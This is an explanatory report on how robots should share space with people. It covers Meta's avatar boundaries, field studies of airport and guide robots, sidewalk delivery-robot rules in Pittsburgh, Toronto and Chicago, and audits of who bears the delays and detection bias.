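The defaults now depend on age, according to Meta's *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds*. (The exact ages can vary by region.)

| User | Default setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–12 | On for everyone | Nobody can turn the boundary off |
| Teenagers | On for people they don't know | The teenager, unless a parent has locked it |
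| Adults | On for people they don't know | The user |

Even when both people turn the boundary off, a small one remains so that two avatars can't stand in the same place. A robot similarly needs a minimum limit that personal settings can't remove.

Meta's rule protects people well when they disagree about how close to stand. Someone who wants more room doesn't have to argue for it or explain why, and the other person loses little beyond an easy high five. In December 2023 Meta adjusted the barrier to make high fives easier. Sharma mentions feedback from users but gives no figures on whether the boundary made them more comfortable. The platform has become less important to Meta. Ahmad (2026) reports in *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* that in March 2026 the company said it would end the virtual reality version, then decided about a day later to keep it with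 limited support. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that most of Horizon Worlds is moving to a new app for mobile games.

### When a personal limit blocks a corridor

Suppose a woman is standing against one wall of a clinic corridor 150 centimeters wide, with her body centered 30 centimeters from the wall. A robot 50 centimeters wide that keeps as close as it can to the other wall will pass 95 centimeters from her, measured from center to center. Under the rule, the robot can pass if her comfort distance is 60 or 90 centimeters, but not if it is 140.

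In Horizon Worlds, the distance affects only the two people who disagree about it, but in the corridor, stopping the robot also delays medicine for the patient in the room at the far end. The woman against the wall may not know that he exists. The problem is worse if the robot is guiding a blind visitor, because keeping the woman's comfort distance then stops the visitor as well as the robot.

Meta seems to have foreseen a version of this problem. Engadget's *Meta adds 'personal boundaries' to Horizon Worlds and Venues to fight harassment* reports that when Meta launched the boundary, which could stop somebody from coming up to you, it said avatars would still be able to move past each other so that nobody would get trapped in a corner or doorway.

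A clinic can copy that distinction, though it is harder to apply to physical bodies. When the robot approaches the woman or waits near her, her limit should fully determine how close it may come. When the robot only needs to get past, her limit should give her priority but not keep the robot out of the corridor indefinitely. The robot could wait at a wider spot until she moves on, and then ask whether it may pass. If she says no or doesn't answer, a nurse can carry the medicine. If the robot is guiding a blind visitor, the visitor and the woman can work it out between them, as two people would without a robot.

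### Stopping, yielding and getting stuck at an airport

People can settle a negotiated norm on the spot by asking, signaling, waiting or yielding, and they do it so smoothly that they rarely notice. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) studied what happens when one of the parties is a robot. They filmed six hours of video around two cleaning robots, one hip-high and one chest-high, at a large European airport, and analyzed 22 short clips in detail.

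In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are walking across a hall toward a robot. The robot would probably have been out of their way in time if it had kept going, but it stops directly in their path. They stop too. After a few seconds, the robot still hasn't moved, and they start to walk around it, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other. Then the robot sets off again, toward the mother and child. The mother has to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past.

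When a robot stops, people in front of it can't tell whether it is letting them pass or is stuck. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term they and others first used for self-driving cars. Stopping can prevent a collision, but it can also block people's way and mislead them. A robot that stops to yield should therefore show that it is yielding and stay where it is until the people have gone by.

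Another clip shows three people in line at a café. The robot heads for the small gap between the first and second. The man in front steps forward and the two women behind him step back to let it through, but it stops and wiggles from side to side. The second woman widens the gap further. The robot then turns away without using the gap and goes around the line on the other side, where the third person has to move as well.

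A couple waiting outside the toilets had to grab their bags because the robot was driving between them and their luggage. The robot then stopped in front of the toilet door.

These clips don't show how often such things happen. Brown and colleagues chose them to illustrate problems, filmed at only one airport, and walked beside the robots with visible cameras, which may have drawn extra attention. They also say the robots moved without trouble much of the time and the delays were brief. But they worry that small frustrations add up, and they think avoiding collisions is too low a standard for a machine that moves among people all day. The cleaning staff also had to do some of the adjusting. When passengers coming off a plane surrounded one robot at a gate, a supervisor had to drive it away by hand.

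### When a robot says "excuse me"

A robot can avoid some of this confusion by speaking. Four of the eight teams behind the ACME recordings of robots and pedestrians also recorded what their robots said. The operators in Singapore and Spain could have their robots say "Excuse me," "Please give way" or "Attention, robot here." Marpally and colleagues found that the operators used the first two phrases in much the same situations, usually in crowds, when people were blocking the robot's path or it was passing very close to them. They used the third as a warning at doorways and blind corners, or when the robot was about to pass someone looking at a phone.

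Operators in Singapore used the warning across a wider range of crowded and open scenes than those in Spain, probably because people don't easily notice a robot at knee height. The Singapore robot was a four-legged machine no more than 40 centimeters tall, while the Spanish one stood 1.33 meters. If designers make a robot small to keep it from looking threatening, it may have to warn people more often.

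How people operated the robot mattered even more. The two Japanese teams used suitcase-shaped robots, with an operator who walked alongside holding the handle, said "excuse me" in person, and pressed a button to record each time. These operators said it much less often than the remote operators played their phrases, although both pairs of teams recorded for about nine or ten hours. They also said it for a different reason. Often nobody was right next to the robot, and the operator was acknowledging that they had made people change course some way off or had cut between visitors and an exhibit.

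The same words were mostly a request when a robot on its own said them, and closer to an apology when a person walking with a robot said them. Marpally and colleagues suggest that pedestrians respond mainly to the person when one is walking with the robot, and that remote operators spoke more because they had less control. The sites and robots also differed, so the operator's presence may not explain the whole difference. Because operators decided when each robot would speak, the recordings show when they thought speech was useful, not whether pedestrians minded being asked to move.

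### Asking through a guide robot

A robot has a stronger justification for asking people to move when it is helping someone get through. Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, had six blind people walk through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot, once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could speak to the people nearby or press a button. One button made the robot say "Excuse me, please move," and another made it ask for help. The table shows how often they had the robot speak for them.

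| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | What the participant said about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 21 | 0% | 57% | 13% | Prefers to do what sighted people do, but his voice didn't carry on a noisy day |
| Woman, 66 | 83% | 88% | 93% | People seemed to pay more attention to the robot |
| Man, 69 | 86% | 100% | 100% | The robot's voice carried better than his |
| Woman, 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Finds it hard to call out to strangers |
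| Man, 54 | 20% | 100% | 100% | Came to trust the robot, though his own voice was fine with two or three people |
| Woman, 24 | 0% | 20% | 55% | The robot was louder, and she couldn't always tell whether anyone was nearby |

The average rose from 48 percent in the first week to 77 percent in the second and third. Six people are too few to show what most blind people would want, and the crowds varied from week to week. The researchers had also placed actors in the way who always moved when asked, so requests may have worked more often than they would elsewhere. Still, the table gives a good reason to let users decide whether the robot should speak, since the youngest man wanted to do his own talking while the youngest woman was relieved that she didn't have to.

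Waiting was usually enough, and nobody needed to ask anyone to move. The robot gave 190 alerts about real visitors or other obstacles that the researchers hadn't staged, and participants got stuck for a long time or decided to step in on only 39 of those occasions. The robot sometimes gave several alerts about one obstacle, so the share of obstacles that needed action may be different. This suggests that a robot should normally wait a little before asking.

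Participants also learned to interpret the robot. The 66-year-old woman learned that when it backed up, turned and tried again, it was looking for a way around. The people in the airport café were seeing a robot for the first time, and they only stared when it made similar small movements. Most bystanders never get three weeks of practice, so designers can't rely on them to learn what a robot's movements mean.

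Visitors with their backs turned usually moved when the robot asked them to, but some foreign visitors didn't understand the language. Participants suggested adding other languages or a beep. The robot also had trouble telling a line from a crowd, so a blind user who trusted its description might ask people to move when they were waiting their turn.

### Who has to move

When a delivery robot says "please give way," it keeps its route and leaves the pedestrian to get out of the way. The pedestrian has to hear the request, understand it, work out where the robot is going and find somewhere to stand. A deaf pedestrian may not hear the request, and a blind one may hear it but not know which way to step. Someone recovering from a hip replacement may understand the request but be unable to move in time.

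A designer can calculate how early the robot would have to speak. If it keeps moving while it talks, the distance it needs is

*D* = *v* · (*t*ₛ + *t*ᵣ + *t*ₘ) + *L*

where *v* is its speed, *t*ₛ is the time the phrase takes, *t*ᵣ is the time the person needs to react, *t*ₘ is the time they need to move, and *L* is the comfort limit. Take a speed of 0.8 meters per second, a phrase of one and a half seconds, a reaction time of one second and a limit of one meter. Someone who can step aside in another second and a half needs the announcement when the robot is 4.2 meters away. Someone who needs eight seconds to turn a wheelchair needs it at 9.4 meters, and at that distance everybody else in the corridor will wonder whether the robot means them.

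It is simpler and safer for the robot to stop before asking people to move, then wait until the way is clear. This protects people who move slowly without requiring the robot to recognize them. If someone doesn't hear the request, the only result is a delay for the robot.

A company could reply that people negotiate for space in the same way. They say "excuse me," squeeze past, wave each other through and sometimes misjudge it. A nurse pushing a medicine cart expects visitors to step aside, and nobody thinks she has wronged them. If it is fair for her to take a few seconds of someone's time, it may also be fair for a robot carrying the same medicine.

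This is a good reply to the view that robots should never ask people to move, but it holds only if the robot does its share of the adjusting. Two people who meet in a corridor each turn a little and watch what the other is doing. If the nurse sees a visitor leaning on a cane, she steers around him or waits. Brown and colleagues found little of this mutual adjustment in the airport robots' behavior. They also point out that people understand one another's situations because they have been in them. Someone who has guarded a suitcase outside a toilet knows not to walk between a traveler and his bags. Engineers can program a robot to recognize some of these situations, but the robot has not experienced them itself.

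People also take turns giving way. A visitor who steps aside for a nurse today may need someone to make way for him tomorrow. When a robot passes first, the benefit goes to its owner, who isn't in the corridor to return the favor. Suppose 30 people each lose three seconds by stepping aside, which saves a robot a 20-second detour. Together they lose 90 seconds so that the company can save 20. A human courier might make the same selfish choice, but would have to face 30 annoyed people. A robot feels no embarrassment, and all the others running its software will make the same choice.

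The comparison with human passers-by works better for the guide robot. The blind visitor holding its handle needs to get somewhere, can thank the people who move, and can apologize if the robot has cut into a line. Bystanders have more reason to step aside for her than for a robot delivering food, but they need to be able to tell the two apart. Hata and colleagues note that bystanders may not recognize a suitcase-shaped robot as an aid, as they would a white cane or a guide dog.

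If nobody has agreed beforehand who yields, the people who can move most easily will usually get out of the robot's way, and those who can't will be left facing it. A clinic can make a rule for its own corridor that the robot gives way to everyone unless it is guiding a person or carrying something urgent. On a public sidewalk, neither the company that owns the robot nor the pedestrian in front of it has the authority to make that rule for everyone else.

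## Setting public rules for delivery robots on sidewalks

Cities, states and universities have ended up making the rules for sidewalk robots because most people who meet one are bystanders. Customers who prefer a human courier can often say so. Hoodline's *1st Ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026) reports that people in Chicago can opt out of robot delivery in their food-ordering apps. People along the robot's route don't have that option, so if they want it to slow down, keep off a ramp or stay out of their neighborhood, they have to negotiate a norm through complaints, hearings, surveys and votes.

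### A blocked ramp in Pittsburgh

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was sitting on the ramp she needed to get onto the sidewalk on the other side. According to her account on the website of NCDJ, a center for disability journalism, the robot stayed there as the walk signal ran out, and she was still in the road when the light turned green for traffic. She forced her wheelchair up the curb beside the ramp.

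The university paused its test of the robots the same day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Earlier that month, another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had said a Starship robot blocked her on a sidewalk, The Spoon noted. By Friday the robots were returning, Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*.

Ackerman was frightened, but her complaint was mainly about access. A stop-distance test would have missed the problem, because the same robot waiting a meter to one side of the ramp might not have bothered her. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people accused her of "whining", since no car had hit her.

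The public had little say in the decision. Residents could question Starship's staff at a community meeting in August, but TribLIVE reported after the incident that nobody had yet asked the Oakland Planning and Development Corporation, a neighborhood organization, for its views. The state legislature later favored the companies by classifying delivery robots as pedestrians.

Other disabled people recognized the situation. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer, described waiting with her guide dog for a robot that didn't move out of their way. Girma (2020) connects this with disabled activists' protests for access to the streets in the 1960s and 1970s. A robot parked on a curb cut blocks, for a minute or two, access that those protests won.

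### Toronto's ban

In September 2021, Ontario's transport ministry proposed a pilot that would let cities allow robots on their sidewalks, and asked for comments by November 15. On that day, the Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee, whose members include residents and city councillors, heard from disabled people about getting around the city and voted unanimously to recommend a ban.

The Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee also asked its chair, councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam, to make sure the necessary amendments reached the council (*Automated Micro-Utility Devices*, 2021). Wong-Tam's letter, *Automated Micro-Utility Device Oversight and Regulations* (City of Toronto, 2021), supplied the wording for a bylaw, including a C$150 fine for leaving a robot on a sidewalk. The city's infrastructure committee backed the ban in early December, and the council passed it on December 17.

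Toronto's ban on sidewalk robots was to last until a provincial pilot was in place, according to Carey's *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* (2021). The AODA Alliance, a group that campaigns for Ontario's accessibility law, wrote in *Important Victory! Toronto City Council Today Banned Robots from Sidewalks* (2021) that city staff were to consult further and study the matter in the first half of 2022, and that people could still use robots on private property.

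Wong-Tam's letter gives no count of collisions or blocked sidewalks. It relies on what disabled people told the committee and on the city's legal duty to remove barriers, and it describes the robots as a hazard for children, older residents, and people with low vision or limited mobility. The council acted on these concerns about access and injury before there was much of a local record to examine. Waiting for that record would have meant waiting for some people to get stuck in the road, which is a reason to act early even if the decision could be called hasty.

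Tiny Mile withdrew its pink robots with heart-shaped eyes before the vote and said it wanted to work with the authorities and the accessibility community, Global News reported. A Toronto robotics startup opposed the ban in a letter to the council titled *Robots Improve Accessibility. Regulate Them, Don't Ban Them* (2021). A petition, *Stop Toronto City Hall from banning innovation*, drew 2,365 signatures. Its author claimed no connection to any robotics company and expected small robots to make delivery and accessibility cheaper for everyone.

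### Chicago's pilot

Chicago began debating sidewalk delivery robots after it had allowed them. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) described a pilot that would require companies to have a permit with operating conditions. Coco Robotics began deliveries in December 2024, and Serve Robotics followed in September 2025, covering 14 neighborhoods.

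That autumn a resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition asking the city to pause the program. By December 10 it had 2,350 signatures and 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The companies told CBS News that their robots slow down near pedestrians and can't exceed 5 miles per hour. Coco also offered to meet Robertson. The companies' permits require them to report injuries. The city also reviews monthly reports from them, according to the Chicago Sun-Times (2026).

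In February 2026 Daniel La Spata, alderman for the 1st Ward, held a virtual meeting with both companies, which wanted to expand there. Residents asked about accessibility, safety and what happens to the robots' data, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. An online survey then drew about 500 responses. In *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, La Spata (2026) announced that 83.7 percent of respondents from the ward strongly disagreed with further expansion. Coco could keep its small area east of Wood Street, but neither company could expand beyond its current territory in the ward.

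The resulting limit only restricted where robots could operate. It didn't make the robots already east of Wood Street slower, narrower or less intrusive, and their neighbors' objections brought no relief to people who live there. We also can't tell from the survey result how many respondents feared injury, how many worried about blocked sidewalks and how many simply disliked having robots around. Of the decisions in these three cities, discomfort alone was most likely to affect this one, because residents could vote no without proving a hazard.

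In March two robots, one from each company, crashed into bus shelters within a week. Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian group, called for the robots' removal. Government Technology reported that the pilot will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts. In early September a group of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk after leaving their station together. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reported that the company apologized for a "sidewalk deployment error" and said it had cleared the robots within minutes.

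### The limits other cities chose

Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) reported that ten states and Washington, D.C., had explicitly authorized sidewalk robots by March 2021. The rules differ a great deal. *Council hearing considers raising sidewalk delivery robot weight limit to 275 pounds* (2025), a machine-written summary of a hearing in Washington, describes a bill that would roughly triple the city's maximum weight. Officials had paused new permits while they wrote regulations. San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) allows at most three devices and has applicants list the operating hours, the boundary streets and the width of each sidewalk on the route.

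| Place | Status | Top speed on sidewalks | Maximum weight | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | State law | 12 mph | 500 lb, unloaded | Robots count as pedestrians |
| Ontario | Proposal, 2021 | 10 km/h (6 mph) | 125 kg (276 lb) | 74 cm wide; must yield to pedestrians |
| Toronto | Ban, 2021 | None allowed | None allowed | Private property exempt |
| Chicago | Pilot to May 2027 | 5 mph, according to the companies | Not given | Ward-level caps on territory |
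| Washington, D.C. | Bill heard in 2025 | Not given | 90 lb; the bill would allow 275 lb | New permits paused |
| San Francisco | Permit form, 2025 | Not given | Not given | Three devices; route mapped in advance |

A robot at Pennsylvania's limits would hit someone with almost seven times the energy of a robot at the limits Ontario proposed. If a robot takes half a second to react and then slows by two meters per second every second, it needs about 2.4 meters to stop from Chicago's 5 miles per hour and almost 10 meters from Pennsylvania's 12. A robot that feels safe at the lower speed could therefore be alarming at the higher one, even if it passes at the same distance.

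None of these figures guarantees a wheelchair user enough room to get by. On a sidewalk 150 centimeters wide, a robot of Ontario's maximum width leaves 76 centimeters if it hugs the edge. A wheelchair 65 centimeters wide would have about five centimeters to spare on each side, less than the user's knuckles may need. To protect access directly, a city would require that

*S* − *R* ≥ *C*

where *S* is the usable width of the sidewalk, *R* is the width of the robot and *C* is the clear width that must remain. If *C* were 120 centimeters, that robot could use only sidewalks at least 194 centimeters wide. San Francisco's maps would let an inspector check this before the first delivery. But a tree, a café table or a second robot reduces *S*, so the robot would also have to measure the gap as it went.

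### From a ban to a complaint line

A ban protects people without anyone having to measure their comfort or judge how well a robot drives, but it can also prohibit useful robots. Wong-Tam's draft covered any automated or remotely controlled device that moves itself or performs tasks under power, unless it carries passengers. That would include a robot that clears snow from the sidewalk or carries a disabled person's shopping.

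A ban also works only if somebody enforces it. If a robot makes 20 deliveries a day and an inspector fines it $150 every day, the fine adds $7.50 to each delivery. The same fine once a month adds 25 cents, which a company might happily pay.

A conditional pilot lets a city observe the robots before committing to them, but officials have to decide beforehand what would count as failure. When Chicago approved its pilot, the transport commissioner wanted to learn whether the robots could operate without inconveniencing other people on the sidewalk, according to Smart Cities Connect. Injury reports don't measure that inconvenience, because they leave out anyone who backs off the sidewalk in time to avoid being hit.

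Unlike a permanent authorization, a pilot with an end date requires the robots' supporters, rather than their opponents, to win a vote. Chicago's robots, for example, have to leave in May 2027 unless their supporters win a vote to keep them.

An operating permit can set limits street by street, such as three robots between certain hours on sidewalks of a known width. A city can refuse or revoke the permit without passing a new law. However, the city needs staff to check the maps, and a cap of three robots may suit a test better than a working business.

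A vague permit condition does little. Ontario's proposal required robots to yield to pedestrians but didn't specify how. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found that in practice people yielded to the robots. The robots honked at people in their way or asked them to move, but quietly drove around dogs, signs and boxes. Since they can evidently drive around obstacles, a city could require them to drive around people too.

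A data-sharing duty requires a company to give the city some of the data its robots record. The most publicized example so far is voluntary and covers obstacles other than the robots themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Coco agreed to send BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, the hazards that its roughly 1,000 robots find. A blind pedestrian could then learn about a fallen scooter before tripping over it. But a city deciding whether to keep the robots would need records that a company has less reason to volunteer, such as how often a robot stopped on a curb cut, how close it came to people and how many people left the sidewalk.

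A complaint line is cheap and can reveal problems nobody thought of. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge says complaints are infrequent and typically come from someone a robot has treated "brusquely", according to POWER Orlando's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). That may mean the robots rarely bother anyone, or that few of the people they bother complain. Suppose 75 robots each make ten trips a day and pass 50 people per trip. If one encounter in 1,000 forces somebody off the sidewalk, that happens about 37 times a day. If only one in 500 of those people complains, the city gets a complaint about every two weeks.

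Ontario's proposal would have made complaining easier by requiring each robot to display a number and its operator's contact details. But a blind pedestrian couldn't read them, and a reply the next morning would have been too late for Ackerman, who needed the robot to move before the light changed. Pedestrians also need a faster way to move a robot, such as a large button on it that makes it leave the ramp.

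### What disabled pedestrians asked for

In participatory design, the people a product will affect help shape it. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, and eight people who develop or study robots. They then held four online workshops, each pairing a disabled person with a roboticist.

All 15 participants worried about competing with robots for scarce sidewalk space and curb cuts. When shown a picture of several robots together on a sidewalk, 14 reacted negatively. Some expected to have to move onto the grass, where a wheelchair can sink after rain, or into the street, where they might not find a way back up. Still, 12 of the 15 were interested in using delivery robots, but they thought delivery alone wasn't enough of a benefit to disabled people.

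Those percentages help answer a question that the public disputes left open, whether disabled people who want deliveries disagree with disabled people who meet the robots outside. At least 11 of the 15 must have been interested in using a robot and also disliked the idea of meeting a group of them. These people want their groceries delivered and the ramp kept clear, and a good rule could allow both.

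The participants didn't agree on a design. Large robots seemed more frightening and more likely to block the way, but a wheelchair user might not notice a small one in time. Three participants pointed out that a robot that stops to let someone pass might stop exactly where their wheelchair was heading. Nine wanted robots to announce themselves, while others noted that sounds get lost or become confusing in a crowd. Han and colleagues used pictures and videos, so these are expectations rather than reactions to robots in the street. The fifteen participants, whose average age was 32, also can't represent everyone with a mobility disability.

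The roboticists explained why companies often neglect such concerns. One described an employer that ranked features by how many people they would affect, which pushes accessibility down the list. As with overall coverage, a large total hides the effect on a small group. The regulations the roboticists suggested included a minimum distance from people, a limit on the number of robots on one street, and a requirement that robots change their route when someone approaches a curb cut.

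The workshops produced designs for four robots: one that carries its user's cargo, one that fetches groceries in a store, one that guides people across the street and one that plows snow. A ban with Wong-Tam's wording would have kept three of the four off Toronto's sidewalks. An exemption for robots that help a disabled person or keep the sidewalk passable would solve much of this problem, but it would give companies a reason to describe every delivery robot as an accessibility aid.

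### Who was in the room

Unlike Pittsburgh and Chicago's 1st Ward, Toronto gave disabled people a standing committee that put its own proposal before the council. Wong-Tam told CCentral that the committee's job was to get the council to hear disabled people. Disability organizations also pressed the council. March of Dimes Canada wrote in support of the ban, and the AODA Alliance drafted a letter that people could send to councillors.

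The committee met by video at 9:30 on a Monday morning, which spared wheelchair users the journey, but many people would have been at work. Chicago's online survey was easier to fit into a day but also easier to miss. Its published result covers residents of the ward, not people who work there or walk through it. About 500 responses is close to 1 percent of a typical Chicago ward's population, and people who feel strongly are the most likely to answer.

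Companies have staff to talk to cities. Coco, for example, employs a head of government relations, while Robertson and Ackerman had to find the time themselves. The companies mainly argue that small robots replace cars, which pollute and clog the streets. La Spata accepted that deliveries add to congestion but wanted other ways to reduce it. Officials have a harder time hearing from satisfied customers. Someone who can't easily leave home and depends on deliveries has a stake in the outcome, but may never learn that the ward is holding a survey.

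For *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (2021), Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues interviewed 24 people in Pittsburgh and Seattle, including officials, disabled activists and company representatives. Ackerman, who had made the original complaint, helped study the policy. She had noticed a problem that the robot's engineers evidently hadn't, and her co-authors and the interviewees had their own views, so her role seems defensible even though a critic might call it a conflict of interest.

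### Whether the public should decide

The case for public negotiation starts from consent. Bystanders can't agree to each robot they meet, so the nearest practical substitute is a say in the rules. This consent is weak for anyone who loses the vote. A ward where most residents liked robots could have used the same survey to approve a fleet that regularly blocked the only ramp a wheelchair user can reach.

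Supporters of negotiation can answer that some things shouldn't be put to a vote. US regulations already require accessible sidewalks, so a city can treat a clear path and unblocked curb cuts as fixed requirements and let residents negotiate the rest, such as operating hours and the number of robots. Deciding which discomforts should count still requires reasons as well as votes.

Negotiation also draws on what residents know, such as which corner floods, where the school lets out and which side of the street has the usable ramp. Engineers could and should learn this by hiring disabled testers and mapping the streets, which doesn't require a vote of the whole ward. But the companies in Han and colleagues' interviews often waited until something went wrong. A hearing gives them a reason to do this work earlier.

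People often complain that hearings and petitions favor the loudest voices. A city could instead invite a random sample of residents, but that can leave out the people with the most at stake. If 1.5 percent of residents use wheelchairs, a random panel of 50 has a 47 percent chance of including none of them. A city should therefore reserve places for disabled residents, as Toronto in effect does with its committee. Because disabled residents would still be outnumbered, their concerns shouldn't need majority support to prevail.

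Public decisions are also slow. Chicago approved its pilot in 2022 and may not settle the robots' future until 2027, and companies can replace their software many times in between. The University of Pittsburgh stopped its robots in an afternoon, but they came back within the week, before anyone had asked the neighborhood organization for its opinion. A city could combine some of that speed with public consultation by letting an official suspend a fleet immediately after a serious incident and leaving the lasting rule to the council.

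Finally, local negotiation produces a patchwork of rules. A robot may be legal on one side of Wood Street but not on the other, and a blind visitor can't be expected to know which rules apply on which block. Companies dislike the patchwork because every border costs them money, but pedestrians have a better reason, which is that they need to predict what a robot will do. A state could set one maximum speed, one minimum clear width and one rule for curb cuts, and let cities decide where robots may go and how many. Pennsylvania's limit of 12 miles per hour shows the risk of statewide standards. If the state sets a weak standard and forbids cities to improve on it, pedestrians get a uniform rule but less protection, so cities should be free to set stricter limits than the state's.

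## Checking who bears the cost

A limit can seem fair and still put most of the discomfort or delay on a few people. Collision counts and average ratings won't reveal this, so whoever sets the limit, whether a council or a clinic, needs an audit that looks for those people. The auditor names the groups that might be affected and measures group coverage, delay and detours. They then examine the worst-off tenth and look for people who have stopped coming.

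### Naming the groups

An auditor should list the groups before seeing any results, so that they aren't tempted to report only those the robot serves well. A clinic's list might include wheelchair users, people with canes, blind and deaf patients, children, older people, women and men, and local ethnic groups. It should also include the cleaners and visitors who encounter the robot but receive nothing from it.

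A broad label such as "mobility aid user" can hide large differences. In *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025), people who use mobility aids looked at pictures of 52 sidewalk barriers. Mobility scooter users judged 46 percent of the barriers impassable, while cane users judged only 28 percent impassable. Similarly, a robot parked in a corridor may block someone on a scooter but only annoy someone with a cane.

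Results are less certain for smaller groups. If 24 of 30 wheelchair users asked are comfortable with a limit, the true share of wheelchair users who are comfortable with it could easily be from 63 to 90 percent. Even if all 30 are comfortable, as many as one in ten wheelchair users overall might not be. For small groups, the auditor should talk to each person individually and publish the number of people as well as the percentage.

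### People the robot fails to see

A limit protects people only if the robot notices them. If a limit suits a share *q* of a group, and the robot misses a share *m* of its members, the share it protects is roughly

*q* · (1 − *m*)

If coverage is 80 percent and the robot misses 20 percent of people, the result is 64 percent. This estimate is pessimistic because a robot that misses someone in one camera image may find them in the next.

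Camera software that detects pedestrians misses some groups more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps by gender and skin tone were only 1.19 and 0.44 points, but at night the detectors missed significantly more women than men.

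Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together or were side-on to the camera. A patient who stands still to let a robot pass may therefore be harder for it to detect. The detector that missed the fewest people also had the smallest gaps between groups, so a clinic wouldn't have had to choose between accuracy and fairness.

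A robot that recognizes patients by face to apply their personal limits must first detect their faces. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labeled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, and found that face detection worked notably less well for Black people. A Black patient who has asked for extra room would then be more likely than other patients to get the default distance.

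Even measuring how well robots detect wheelchair users is hard, because the common street datasets don't distinguish them from other pedestrians. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) provides over 28,000 labeled images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot. But graduate students played these people, and they may not sit or move like someone who has used a wheelchair for years.

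Designers can make comfort limits depend less on recognizing people. A laser scanner measures the distance to an object without having to decide whether it is a person. If the robot keeps its full comfort distance from anything it can't confidently identify as furniture, people its camera software misses will still get enough room. But the robot will also keep away from some coat stands and get stuck more often.

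### Who gets held up

A robot can also cost people time. The delay it adds is

added delay = time with the robot − time without it

A simulation can replay the same morning at a clinic without the robot, which a real clinic can't do. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether the best way for a robot to get past people depends on who those people are.

The researchers started with 600 synthetic personas, written descriptions of invented people that covered things like patience, trust in technology and mobility needs. They gave each description, without demographic details such as age or sex, to a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and used it to choose how the person would react to a robot in eight situations, for example by slowing down, yielding or making a detour. A fixed formula turned the answers into settings for a simulated pedestrian, including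 a walking speed of 0.6 to 1.8 meters per second and a preferred clearance of 30 to 120 centimeters.

The robot used one of three strategies. In reactive avoidance, it kept going until a conflict was imminent. In early yielding, it pulled aside and waited. In reciprocal avoidance, it assumed that it and the pedestrian would share the adjusting. The researchers tried each strategy in 312 episodes, such as head-on meetings and bottlenecks, with each of eight populations. That made 7,488 robot runs, which they compared with 2,496 runs without a robot.

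| Result | Reactive avoidance | Early yielding | Reciprocal avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Average delay per pedestrian | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay in the worst tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

Early yielding sounds the most considerate, but it led to the most collisions with pedestrians and delayed them more than reciprocal avoidance did.

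In the main experiment, the researchers gave a deadline to 202 personas who were in no great hurry, leaving the rest of their descriptions unchanged. Two strategies then swapped places in 8.6 percent of rankings by the robot's travel time, compared with 22.4 percent of rankings by average pedestrian delay and 23.9 percent of rankings by delay in the worst tenth. When people were in a hurry, they lost less time to robots that used reactive or reciprocal avoidance, but more to robots that yielded early.

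A company that tests only how fast its robot finishes deliveries might rank the robot's strategies much the same at a commuter station as in a park. It could easily miss that the strategy that delays people least in the park delays them more at the station.

The exact percentages depend on the simulation. When Tan and colleagues used another model of how pedestrians move, reversals by average delay rose from 10.5 to 35.2 percent in the scenes they compared. Reversals by robot travel time stayed at about 3 percent or less.

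A more serious limitation is that no real people took part, and the researchers haven't calibrated their personas' behavior against real pedestrians. The simulation also represents every pedestrian as a disk and doesn't model assistive devices. A persona with mobility needs may walk more slowly, but it doesn't take up as much space as a wheelchair user or need room to turn. A clinic therefore can't use the results to predict how long a wheelchair user would have to wait at a narrow doorway.

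An auditor could find out whom the robot delays by timing people in the same corridor on days with and without it. The auditor should record detours in both meters and seconds, because the same detour takes some people longer. Ten extra meters take about seven seconds at a brisk walk, but 25 seconds for someone who moves at 0.4 meters per second.

### The worst-off tenth

In the simulation, the most delayed tenth of pedestrians had about four times the average delay under every strategy, so they bore roughly 40 percent of the total delay.

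These figures don't show whether the same people would be delayed every time. If a different tenth is delayed each day, the burden evens out. But a hospital porter who walks with a limp and loses five seconds at each of 20 encounters per shift would lose about seven hours over 250 shifts. An auditor therefore has to follow the same people over many encounters.

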